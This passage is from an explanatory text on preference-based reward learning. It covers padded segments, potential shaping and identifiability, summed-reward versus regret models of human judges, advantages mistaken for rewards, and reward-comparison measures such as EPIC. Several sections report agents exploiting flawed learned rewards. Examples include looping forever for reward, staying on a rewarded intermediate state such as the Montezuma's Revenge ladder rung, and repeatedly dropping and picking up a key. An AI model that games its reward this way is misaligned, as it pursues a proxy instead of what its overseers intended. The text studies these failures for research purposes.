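Suppose each step before termination has a reward of −1. Segment A enters the goal on its first step and then spends two steps in the finished state, so its return is −1 + 0 + 0 = −1. Segment B wanders for three steps, for a return of −3. Under the model, the probability that A is preferred is 0.88. If the learner adds 2 to the reward of every step before termination, A's return rises by 2 to 1 and B's rises by 6 to 3, so the probability that A is preferred falls to 0.12. A judge's choice of A is then evidence against the shifted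 reward, because the loss on that choice is 2.13 instead of 0.13.

Knox and colleagues built such pairs for human judges from segments that ended at the destination or in a collision with a sheep, the two ways the van can end an episode. They moved each segment one or two steps earlier, filled the gap at the end with steps in the finished state, and paired the result with the original. Fifty participants gave a total of 1,812 preferences over these and ordinary pairs.

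The summed-reward model did much worse without the padded pairs. Knox and colleagues score a policy at 1 if it is optimal and 0 if it does as well as moving at random. With all the human preferences, the model's policy scored above 0.9. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell to −12.7. Their rival model, based on regret, scored 0.999 without those pairs, because a shift in the reward that changes which actions are optimal also changes its predictions. The human result comes from a single delivery map, but the summed-reward model also did worse without early endings in tests with scripted judges on 100 randomly generated maps. This happened even though the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each condition. In the main experiment, which included early endings, the model was near-optimal on 91 of the 100 maps after 3,000 answers.

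A score as low as −12.7 suggests a van that drives around indefinitely, losing reward at every step. The team had seen such policies before. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which uses the same delivery domain, explains that a poorly learned reward can produce a policy that avoids terminal states forever, with a true return of minus infinity. The purpose of the 0.999 discount factor is to keep such scores finite.

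Padding introduces its own bias, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. The designer assumes that the reward after the end is zero, and the judges may not share that assumption. If finishing one delivery frees the van to start another profitable one, a judge may prefer a quick finish for that reason. Because the learner has to value the finished state at zero, it can fit this preference only by giving the steps before the end less reward than they should have. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes the same zero-reward continuation for a related ambiguity, in a model where people judge by something other than summed reward.

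Kostrikov and colleagues learn the value of the finished state instead of assuming it is zero. If that state gives a reward of z per step, entering it is worth an extra γz / (1 − γ), the same expression as the termination penalty in the corridor. Adding a constant to every reward, including z, then does no harm, because the task in effect never ends. They learn z from an expert's demonstrations. A preference learner would have to learn it from comparisons between finished and unfinished segments, so it would still need padded pairs and judges who could say how much they value the time after the end.

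## Which other reward functions fit the same preferences?

Several changes to a reward function can be undetectable from a judge's answers: adding a constant to every reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, moving reward from one step to another, or changing the rewards of moves the agent can never make. Whether comparisons are enough to detect these changes depends on what the judge compares and what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

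Skalse and colleagues worked out much of the answer in 2022 and published it in 2023. For each kind of data, they group together the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group, but not the right function within it. As with Maria's lunches, this ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group serves the purpose equally well.

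Suppose every step in the corridor earns the same reward, either −1, −2 or +1. An error-free judge who compares segments of equal length always declares a tie, so all three reward functions fit the same preferences, even though only the negative ones send the agent to the goal. If the judge also compares one step with two steps, the answers distinguish +1 from the negative rewards. Rewards of −1 and −2 still fit the same preferences, which is harmless if the agent only has to reach the goal. It would matter to an engineer who wanted to add a separate fuel penalty and needed to know how large the step penalty was in comparison.

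### Moving reward from one step to another

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a change called potential shaping in 1999. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s, and sets it to 0 in terminal states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

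In the same corridor, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting (γ = 1), we can set the potential of each cell to the best return still available from it: −3 at the start, then −2, −1 and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns −1 + (−2) − (−3) = 0, as does every other step forward. A step back from the second cell to the start earns −1 + (−3) − (−2) = −2.

| Route from the start to the goal | Original return | Return after shaping |
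|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, none back | −3 | 0 |
| 5 steps, one back | −5 | −2 |
| 7 steps, two back | −7 | −4 |

Every complete route gains 3, so the differences between routes and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Comparing complete routes from the start therefore can't show which reward the judge has in mind, even though one penalises every step and the other penalises only steps back.

The potentials of the cells along the way cancel, because the agent gains each one on entering the cell and loses it on leaving. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, in general, a stretch of n steps adds γⁿ times the potential of its last state, minus the potential of its first. If the episode ends, the last potential is 0. If it never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿ approaches 0. Either way, the return changes only by minus the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. *Partial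 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse. If two reward functions give returns that differ by the same constant on every trajectory from a state, potential shaping accounts for the difference.

Potential shaping does no harm to an agent trained in the same environment. It changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average reward the same. For example, if a step on ice is equally likely to end in either of two cells, the designer can add 1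 to the reward for ending in one cell and subtract 1 from the reward for ending in the other.

The harmful constant shift from the corridor differs from a transformation on the list only at the step into the goal. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every cell before the goal adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to each ordinary step. The goal's potential has to be 0, so the step into the goal gains 20, which is 18 more. If a learner instead adds 2 to every step, including the last, the agent loses exactly that 18 by finishing.

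Potential shaping can change preferences between routes that start in different places. In the undiscounted corridor, walking straight to the goal has a return of −3 from the far end and −1 from the cell next to the goal, so a judge who goes by returns prefers the shorter walk. After the shaping in the table, both walks have a return of 0. Doubling the potential gives the longer walk a return of 3 and the shorter one a return of 1, which reverses the preference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that for any two trajectory distributions with different starting-state distributions, some potential can reverse the preference between them. Skalse and colleagues say that potential shaping leaves comparisons of complete trajectories unchanged only if its potential is the same in every starting state.

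### What unlimited comparisons would settle

The theorems cover several kinds of comparison. A fragment here is a stretch of behaviour that can start anywhere and have any length. A complete trajectory begins in a starting state and runs until the episode ends, or forever if it never ends. A judge with Bradley-Terry errors sometimes picks the option with the lower return, and does so more often when the two returns are close. A lottery gives a probability to each of several trajectories, and the judge picks the lottery with the higher expected return.

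| What the judge compares | Changes that even unlimited answers cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry errors | Changes to impossible moves |
| Complete trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to moves the agent can never reach |
| Fragments, without errors | Multiplication by a positive number; changes to impossible moves; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
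| Complete trajectories, without errors | At least the same potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and changes to unreachable moves; the full list is unknown |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | Exactly the same potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and changes to unreachable moves |

Fragments with Bradley-Terry errors leave nothing open that matters in the same environment, because fragments can have different lengths. The proof compares a single step with a fragment that contains no steps at all and so has a return of 0. If the step's reward is r, the judge prefers it with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−r), which gives

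r = ln(P / (1 − P))

If a judge prefers the step 27 per cent of the time, for example, the step's reward is ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. By repeating this for every step, the learner can recover the whole reward function, including its zero point.

The padded pairs in Knox and colleagues' delivery task serve the same purpose as comparing a step with nothing, which nobody would ask a person to do directly. A segment that ends early is in effect a shorter fragment. When all segments have the same number of steps before the end, there is no such comparison and the constant cancels.

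Comparing segments of equal length can still reveal some changes to the reward function that comparing complete routes doesn't. In the undiscounted corridor, a segment with two steps forward has a return of −2, as does a segment with one step forward and then one back, so a judge who goes by summed rewards should choose each about half the time. After shaping, their returns are 0 and −2, and the predicted probability of choosing the two forward steps rises to 0.88.

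Preferences between segments of equal length can also fail to distinguish reward functions that differ by more than a constant. For example, if a grid is coloured like a chessboard and every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, a four-step segment has two moves from black cells and two from white cells. Adding 1 to the reward for each move from a black cell and subtracting 1 for each move from a white cell therefore leaves the return of every four-step segment unchanged. Without discounting, this change is harmless because it is a form of potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when segments have a minimum and a maximum length, as they do in nearly every experiment.

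They also assume that the learner knows the discount factor, γ. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of single steps contain no information about it. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait one step and collect 2. It should wait if γ is above 0.5, but a judge who compares one step at a time gives the same answers whatever γ is.

### Why a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more

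According to the table, a judge with Bradley-Terry errors leaves fewer changes undetected than a perfect judge. This is because the perfect judge's ranking follows from which of the choice probabilities exceed one half, but the probabilities can't be recovered from the ranking alone.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the missing information changes the best action. An agent can take a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes:

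Win 11 or lose 10: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.5

Win 9 or lose 10: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5

The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfect judge comparing outcomes ranks the win above the safe 0 and the safe 0 above the loss, so even unlimited comparisons would not distinguish the two reward functions. Economists call information about order alone ordinal and information that includes relative sizes cardinal, and choosing between risky actions requires cardinal information.

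The Bradley-Terry judge supplies this through mistakes. It prefers the safe 0 to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,000. A learner could in principle tell the reward functions apart by counting these mistakes, but no experiment with people could collect that many answers about one pair. Dividing all the rewards by ten makes it easier, because the judge then prefers the win 75 per cent of the time if it is 1.1 and 71 per cent if it is 0.9. Even so, a learner would need hundreds of answers about the same pair to be reasonably sure which value was correct. The theorem applies to unlimited data, so it is little guide here to what a learner can infer from a few dozen answers.

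A judge can provide the same information much faster by comparing the gamble itself with the safe 0. A single answer from a perfect judge shows whether the gamble is worth taking. The learner can then vary the chance of winning until the judge is indifferent, which happens at 10/21 if the win is 11 and at 10/19 if it is 9. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between lotteries in this way to put numbers on preferences, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem about lotteries builds on their result. The answers still don't determine the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten changes none of the choices.

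A perfect judge can also reveal the relative sizes of rewards without lotteries if rewards add up over several steps. In one of Skalse and colleagues' proofs, an agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. If γ = 0.9, taking the smaller reward twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the larger one once. The judge declares a tie, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards. The gamble doesn't allow such a comparison because each outcome ends the task after one step.

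Short segments can prevent these comparisons even when nothing happens by chance. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent can leave directly or take a longer way out. Suppose the direct exit gives a reward of -10 and the longer way takes two steps that give -4 each. The longer way is better, with a total of -8. If its steps give -6 each, the total is -12 and the direct exit is better. A perfect judge who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because -4 and -6 are both better than -10 and the judge never compares the two-step total with the direct exit.

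All of this depends on errors becoming more common as the gap between the returns shrinks. A judge who answers wrongly a tenth of the time whatever the gap, like one of the scripted judges described earlier, reveals only the order of the returns. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who give some comparisons little attention. An answer that doesn't depend on the difference in reward contains no information about the sign or size of that difference, though it may look like ordinary noise. A learner that treats such an answer as a Bradley-Terry error will estimate that the two options are close in reward.

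*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a related result for learning from people's behaviour instead of their comparisons. In three environments, a learner with the correct model of people's irrationality could infer the reward better from some kinds of irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. That condition is hard to meet because the learner usually has to guess how people make mistakes. If it guesses wrong, it draws false conclusions about the sizes of rewards from those mistakes.

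If a learner must also estimate how noisy the judge is, preferences leave the scale of the reward open as well as its shift. Multiplying both the rewards and the noise by ten doesn't change the predicted probabilities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each language-model response has its own average reward and its own noise level. The paper adds information about how likely single responses are to exceed two fixed levels of quality, which is enough to identify both the rewards and the noise.

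Scripted judges that never err cause the opposite problem. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes some errors, so once the learned reward predicts every answer correctly, scaling it up always improves the fit. In the earlier example of two walks, doubling every reward lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 when the judge picks the walk with the higher return. The size of the rewards then depends on when training stops or on a limit such as PEBBLE's tanh output. In Verma and Metcalf's grid, the judge's answers therefore did not determine the scale of the rewards, just as they did not determine the zero point.

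*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to judges with several objectives. It treats a refusal to compare two trajectories as information instead of discarding the pair. A judge of self-driving cars might refuse because one car is faster and the other is safer. The model gives each trajectory a separate return for each objective, and a refusal becomes more likely when the differences between those returns point in opposite directions. This creates new ambiguities. With two objectives, the formula uses only the sum of the two differences and how far apart they are, so swapping the returns for speed and safety changes none of its predictions. The judge's answers can therefore show that two objectives conflict, but not which return represents speed and which represents safety.

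### Too few answers to divide the credit

The theorems describe the best any learner could do with unlimited data. With a small data set, many more reward functions fit. A reward function for Verma and Metcalf's grid has at least 64 unknown numbers, one for each cell. The judge only picked a winner from each of the 40 pairs, which is much less informative than giving an exact probability for each pair. Even exact probabilities would provide only 40 equations, each for the difference between two returns, and would leave at least 24 of the unknowns free.

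Much of this freedom is in how a segment's total score is divided among its steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of five-step segments that have the same total but very different scores at each step. All these versions fit the judge's answer equally well. The scores in *PAWS* are advantages, which measure how good an action is compared with the alternatives, but the arithmetic is the same for rewards. The differences cause problems when the agent trains, because most methods fit the scores to whole segments and then use them one step at a time. *PAWS* avoids this by updating the policy on whole segments.

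The credit assignment problem is deciding which steps deserve credit for an outcome. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door, and opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In every recorded segment, the agent either does both or does neither. A segment's total reward is then the same whether the reward function gives 1 for the door, 1 for the key or 0.5 for each. More answers about the same segments would not help the learner tell these functions apart. It needs a segment in which the agent picks up the key but doesn't open the door.

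Without such a segment, how the reward is split between the key and the door depends on the learner's biases, not on anything the judge knows. If the learned reward is a table that starts at zero, each comparison raises the rewards for the key and the door by the same amount, so they end up equal. If the table starts with random numbers, the initial difference between them remains. A neural network also applies what it learns about one state to similar-looking states, so its split depends on how the designer describes the states. Verma and Metcalf argued in 2024 that reward functions chosen in this way generalise poorly to behaviour outside the preference data, and proposed giving more credit to steps that help to predict what happens next.

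Potential shaping can safely split the credit almost evenly, so an even split is not wrong in itself. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 0.5 for holding the key gives a reward of 0.45 for picking it up and 0.5 for opening the door. It also subtracts 0.5 for dropping the key and 0.05 for each step of holding it, so picking up the key and then dropping it gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If the recorded agent never drops the key or stands around holding it, the learned reward can fit the data without these penalties. An agent trained on a reward that lacks them can get 0.5 again and again by dropping the key and picking it up.

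Shorter segments make it easier to see which steps deserve credit, but they can make the judge's answers harder to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used complete trajectories in their tomato experiment partly because people's preferences between short segments don't match the sums of rewards within them. They acknowledge that the longer trajectories made credit assignment harder, and suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results.

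## What is learned when people judge by something other than summed reward?

Most of the results so far assume a judge who adds up the rewards in each segment. A script does this by design, but a person may not. Suppose an agent in an open grid is five moves from the goal and every move has a reward of −1. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either, but nearly everyone would pick A.

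Knox and colleagues use a pair like this to introduce their rival model. In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher summed reward because the scrape is penalized and the first car hasn't hit the wall yet.

### Judging by regret

Their proposal is that people compare segments by how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. The value of a state is the best return still available from it. In a task without chance or discounting, the regret of a segment is

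regret = value of the first state − (rewards in the segment + value of the last state)

The first state in the example has a value of −5. Segment A ends three moves from the goal and segment B ends seven moves from it:

Regret of A: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

Regret of B: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

The preference formula keeps its Bradley-Terry shape, with regret in place of return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

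The judge therefore picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−4), or about 0.98.

When outcomes depend on chance, the model defines a segment's regret as minus the sum of its optimal advantages. The optimal advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the value of the state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Each step in A contributes 0 to the regret, and each step in B contributes 2. Regret defined this way does not depend on luck, so if buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision, it has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

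Summed reward and regret predict the same preferences if the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Both segments then have the same starting value and a final value of 0, so only their returns differ.

Knox and colleagues also proved that preferences based on regret identify the optimal policies. Regret is 0 for optimal segments and positive for all others, so a learner with unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs can find the segments that no other segment beats. These segments contain all the optimal actions and no others, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those actions. Any reward function that fits the preferences perfectly must therefore have the same optimal policies as the judge's reward function.

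The proof holds even if the judge never makes a mistake and the learner doesn't know the discount factor. Take the earlier gamble between a safe 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 10. If the win is raised to 11, a perfect judge of this kind prefers the risky action, even in a segment where that action loses. If the win is lowered to 9, the judge prefers the safe action. The learner can tell from these preferences which action is best, but could not tell from a perfect judge of summed reward comparing the same outcomes.

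However, the theorem guarantees the right policies, not the right reward values. Potential shaping doesn't change advantages, so a judge who goes by regret gives the same answers with or without it. In the undiscounted corridor, comparing segments of equal length can distinguish the original reward from its shaped version if the judge sums rewards, but not if the judge goes by regret. Judgments based on regret therefore make the original reward harder to learn, even though they make it easier to learn what to do.

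### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested both models in the delivery grid. They taught participants the reward function, expressed as dollars the van gained and lost, and let them drive the van on practice maps. The researchers could therefore calculate every segment's return and regret under the reward the participants had learned, which is normally impossible with human judges.

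Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments on a map of 10 by 10 cells. Knox and colleagues dropped the answers of people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left the 50 participants and 1,812 preferences mentioned earlier.

They first looked at pairs with the same difference in return, to see whether the values of the first and last states still mattered. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between the change in value and people's choices. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted answers that they had held out:

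| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret predicts people's preferences better than summed reward does, but neither predicts them well, even with the true reward function and a fitted scale.

The regret model's advantage was clearest when answers were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the human preferences into training sets of different sizes. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. The researchers drew all the sets at random from data that included the pairs with early endings, which they had collected only to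 help the summed-reward model.

The regret model did well without expert judges, even though in principle a judge needs to know the best behaviour to measure how far a segment departs from it. The researchers chose a map on which bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is often hard to work out. They tested the model only on that map, with people who had passed a test about the task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people also consider how promising a segment's last state and action are, without making all the regret model's assumptions.

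*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models, where people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning partly by where it seems to be heading. Other new work still assumes that people judge by summed reward, including *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares clips that share a start, a goal and a set of obstacles. The assumption may matter less there, because the summed-reward and regret models predict the same preferences between complete routes from the same start when nothing happens by chance.

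### Advantages mistaken for rewards

If people judge by regret, the usual method learns optimal advantages instead of a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up from the same group, explains why. The method looks for a number for each step such that the sums over segments predict the judge's answers. The same program therefore learns rewards if the judge adds up rewards, and optimal advantages if the judge goes by regret.

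In the undiscounted corridor, the learner would assign 0 to a step forward and −2 to a step back, losing the penalty of 1 per step.

An agent trained with exact advantages as its reward still learns the right policy. The best action in every state earns 0, and any worse action earns a negative reward that later rewards can't offset, so the highest possible total comes from always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the original reward, whatever the discount factor. In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning also needed less experience to find them with learned advantages than with the true reward.

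The trouble starts when the learned advantages contain errors, as they always will with limited data. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps forward and then back. Its advantages add up to 0 − 2 = −2, exactly what the round trip costs under the original reward. Now suppose the learned numbers are all too high by 1.5, which comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal:

Step forward: 0 + 1.5 = 1.5

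Step back: −2 + 1.5 = −0.5

Round trip: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time, whereas an agent that takes the action with the higher number walks to the goal. If the numbers are too low, an agent that treats them as rewards has the opposite bias. Each step gives a negative reward, so the agent has a reason to end the episode even in a task where it should keep going.

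The team tested this in 90 gridworlds of three to ten cells. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of them and continues forever in the other 30. They trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, with segments of one or two steps and judges with or without errors, for 1,080 runs in total. In each run, they compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned number with one that treated the numbers as rewards and maximised their total.

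They predicted the difference from the loop with the highest total learned reward, where a loop is a path that returns to its starting state. The agent that maximises reward should never finish if that total is positive, and always finish if it is negative. The two agents scored differently in 75 runs, and the difference matched the prediction in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

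Mistaking advantages for rewards made no difference in 93 per cent of the runs, which is fairly reassuring. But both agents could have scored equally badly by making the same mistake. The judges were scripts that followed the regret model, and the grids were tiny. The researchers could not explain what makes the highest total reward of any loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance which way the bias will go.

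Padding segments with zero-reward steps after the ending reduced the problem by moving the best action's number in each state closer to 0. Shifting the numbers so that the best was exactly 0 removed every difference in the 90 grids. The researchers advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if the judges had been adding up rewards.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the 2023 work for the claim that maximising the learned function still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. The proof covers exact advantages, but the 75 runs show what can happen when the advantages are approximate.

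The 2023 work also offers an explanation for the method's success with language models. These models are usually trained to give the response with the highest single score. Choosing by highest score is a correct way to use optimal advantages, so the training works whether people judge by reward or by regret.

### Paying for the means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the judges care about where a segment leads, as people do in the regret model, but the learned reward produces the worst possible policy.

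Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the example of a grid where the only reward is for reaching a treasure. People will prefer a walk that approaches the treasure to one that moves away. A learner that assumes the preferred walk earned more reward will assign reward to being near the treasure.

The example in the 2025 paper has three states. The agent begins in a waiting state. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches a stepping stone. There it can stay or move on to a prize, and from the prize it returns to the waiting state. The rewards are 0 in the waiting state, −1 on the stepping stone and M at the prize. The task never ends, so a policy's score is its average reward per step.

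Suppose ε is 0.1 and M is 2. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of ten steps waiting, then one on the stepping stone and one at the prize. It earns −1 + 2 = 1 every twelve steps, or about 0.083 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by staying on the stepping stone.

The judge scores a segment by adding the rewards before its last state to the long-run value of that last state. In a task that never ends, this value measures how much more the agent will earn in total by starting there than by starting in the waiting state:

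Prize: 2 − 0.083 = 1.917

Stepping stone: −1 − 0.083 + 1.917 = 0.833

Each calculation subtracts 0.083 because the agent uses up a step that would otherwise have earned the average.

The judge compares single steps from the same state. In the waiting state, the probability that the judge prefers a step to the stepping stone over a step that stays put is 1 / (1 + e^−0.833), or about 0.70. The learner fits rewards as if the judge were adding up the rewards of the states in each segment, so it assigns the stepping stone a reward 0.833 higher than the waiting state's, when the true reward is 1 lower.

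Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The constant is harmless here because the task never ends. If it is 0, the learned rewards are as follows:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 0.833 |
| Prize | 2 | 1.917 |

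Staying on the stepping stone now earns 0.833 per step, while going round for the prize earns only (0.833 + 1.917) / 12, or about 0.23. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1. The learned reward still predicts the judge's choice probabilities exactly, so testing it on more comparisons of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

Longer segments give the actual rewards more influence on the judge's answers, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the same failure, with the agent averaging −1, if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach. With the numbers above, value has to make up about 64 per cent of the mixture. If the prize is worth 100 and the agent leaves the waiting state only once in a hundred tries, a little over 2 per cent is enough.

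This failure occurs when the agent can't collect a reward often but can remain in a useful, unrewarding state. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it received learned reward for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there. This looks like the same mistake, though learned rewards in real tasks are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

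### Why the two results differ

The judges in these two accounts can give identical answers. Suppose they compare moving on from the stepping stone with staying there. A judge who goes by value sees a gap of 1.083 (1.917 − 0.833, calculated before rounding). A judge who goes by regret sees an advantage of 0 for moving on and −1.083 for staying, which is the same gap. Both choose moving on about 75 per cent of the time.

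Marklund and colleagues allow the learned reward to depend only on the state, so a preference for moving on can only mean that the prize has a higher reward than the stepping stone, which may still have a high reward itself. In the 2023 work, the learned function also depends on the action, so the same preference can mean that staying is a worse action than moving on. With exact advantages, staying has a value of −1.083 at every step and going for the prize has a value of 0.

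Letting the reward depend on the action doesn't solve the problem by itself. Comparisons between two actions in the same state show only the difference between their numbers. Adding 2 to the numbers for both actions on the stepping stone changes none of those answers, but staying would then earn 0.917 per step, while going round for the prize would earn 2 every twelve steps. An agent that takes the action with the higher number would still move on, but one that treats the numbers as rewards to add up over time would stay.

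Comparing segments that start in different states can correct this if the judge accounts for the starting points. Regret does so by subtracting the value of the first state, so an agent gets credit for improving its position and not for starting in a good one. The judges that Marklund and colleagues describe don't subtract it. The reassuring result therefore depends on judges who measure progress and a learned function that includes actions. It also requires either that the function's outputs be very accurate or that the agent use them one step at a time.

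### What judges believe about the agent

The regret model also assumes that the judge expects the agent to act optimally after the segment ends. If two judges want the same thing but one thinks the agent is clumsy, they may prefer different segments. Suppose one segment ends at a narrow bridge two steps from the goal and another ends on a road six steps from it. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off the bridge gives an extra −20. A judge who expects the agent to cross safely values the bridge at −2 and the road at −6, and so prefers the bridge. A judge who expects the agent to fall half the time values the bridge at about −12 and prefers the road.

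*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes the judge's beliefs about the agent in a preference model and derives a limit on how much worse the learned policy can get when those beliefs are wrong. Its human study used driving videos to influence what people believed about the agent, and those beliefs significantly affected which behaviour they preferred. In its gridworld experiments, judges who assumed that the agent would act optimally often did not produce the best policies. If a judge prefers a route without a bridge because they doubt the agent's skill, a learner that ignores this belief may infer that the judge dislikes bridges.

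### Teaching people to follow the model

Researchers can also try to get people to judge by the formula that the learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in its 2026 version, tested this in the delivery grid and a similar game with a spaceship. One experiment showed participants the return or regret of each segment. Another taught them to calculate it themselves, and a third taught them in the delivery grid and then tested them in the spaceship game. The last experiment changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to add up rewards, or which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

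The table shows the percentage of answers that an error-free version of each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for the people the researchers tried to influence towards that model.

| Method | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
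| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants, though the teams overlapped and the games were similar. It also left less room to push people towards regret. Showing people the numbers worked for both models, but it requires researchers to know the reward already. Training people and rewording the question don't require this, but those experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

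Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect calculating regret was too tiring, because participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Adding up rewards is easier, and people who had learned to do it kept doing it in the new game.

A closer match between people's answers and the preference model did not always lead to a better reward function. People trained to add up rewards in the delivery grid followed the summed-reward model closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often produced poor policies. The researchers had generated segments by picking random actions, so the data probably contained too few pairs in which one segment ended early to determine the reward's zero point. Adding 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination early, with scripted answers, improved the results for every training-set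 size.

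## How is the difference between two reward functions measured?

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to plot them side by side. Verma and Metcalf did this for their eight-by-eight grid, and the plots were enough to reveal PEBBLE's wrong sign. The plots showed only the highest reward for any action in each cell and left out the rewards for the other actions.

Gleave and colleagues plotted the rewards for every move in a three-by-three grid, and their examples show how easy it is to misjudge reward functions by eye. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, look quite different but always lead to the same behaviour, because they differ only by potential shaping and scale. Two others, Path and Cliff, have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the agent might slip, their best routes differ, because under Cliff it is better to take a small penalty than to go near a cell with a penalty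 of 4.

Researchers can't plot a reward network cell by cell when its input is camera images, so they need a number instead. Subtracting one reward function from the other gives a misleading number. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant makes the numerical difference large without changing how the reward ranks policies. Conversely, two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

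### EPIC and episode return correlation

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure from Gleave and colleagues, removes potential shaping from both rewards, computes the correlation between what is left of them, and converts that correlation to a distance.

To remove the shaping, EPIC uses the average reward for leaving each state, taken over randomly chosen actions and next states. For a move from s to s′,

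adjusted reward = reward + γ × (average for s′) − (average for s) − γ × (average over all states)

Suppose there are two rooms, X and Y, the discount factor is 0.9, and every move that ends in Y earns 1. A designer then adds potential shaping, with a potential of 0 in X and 10 in Y:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
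| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

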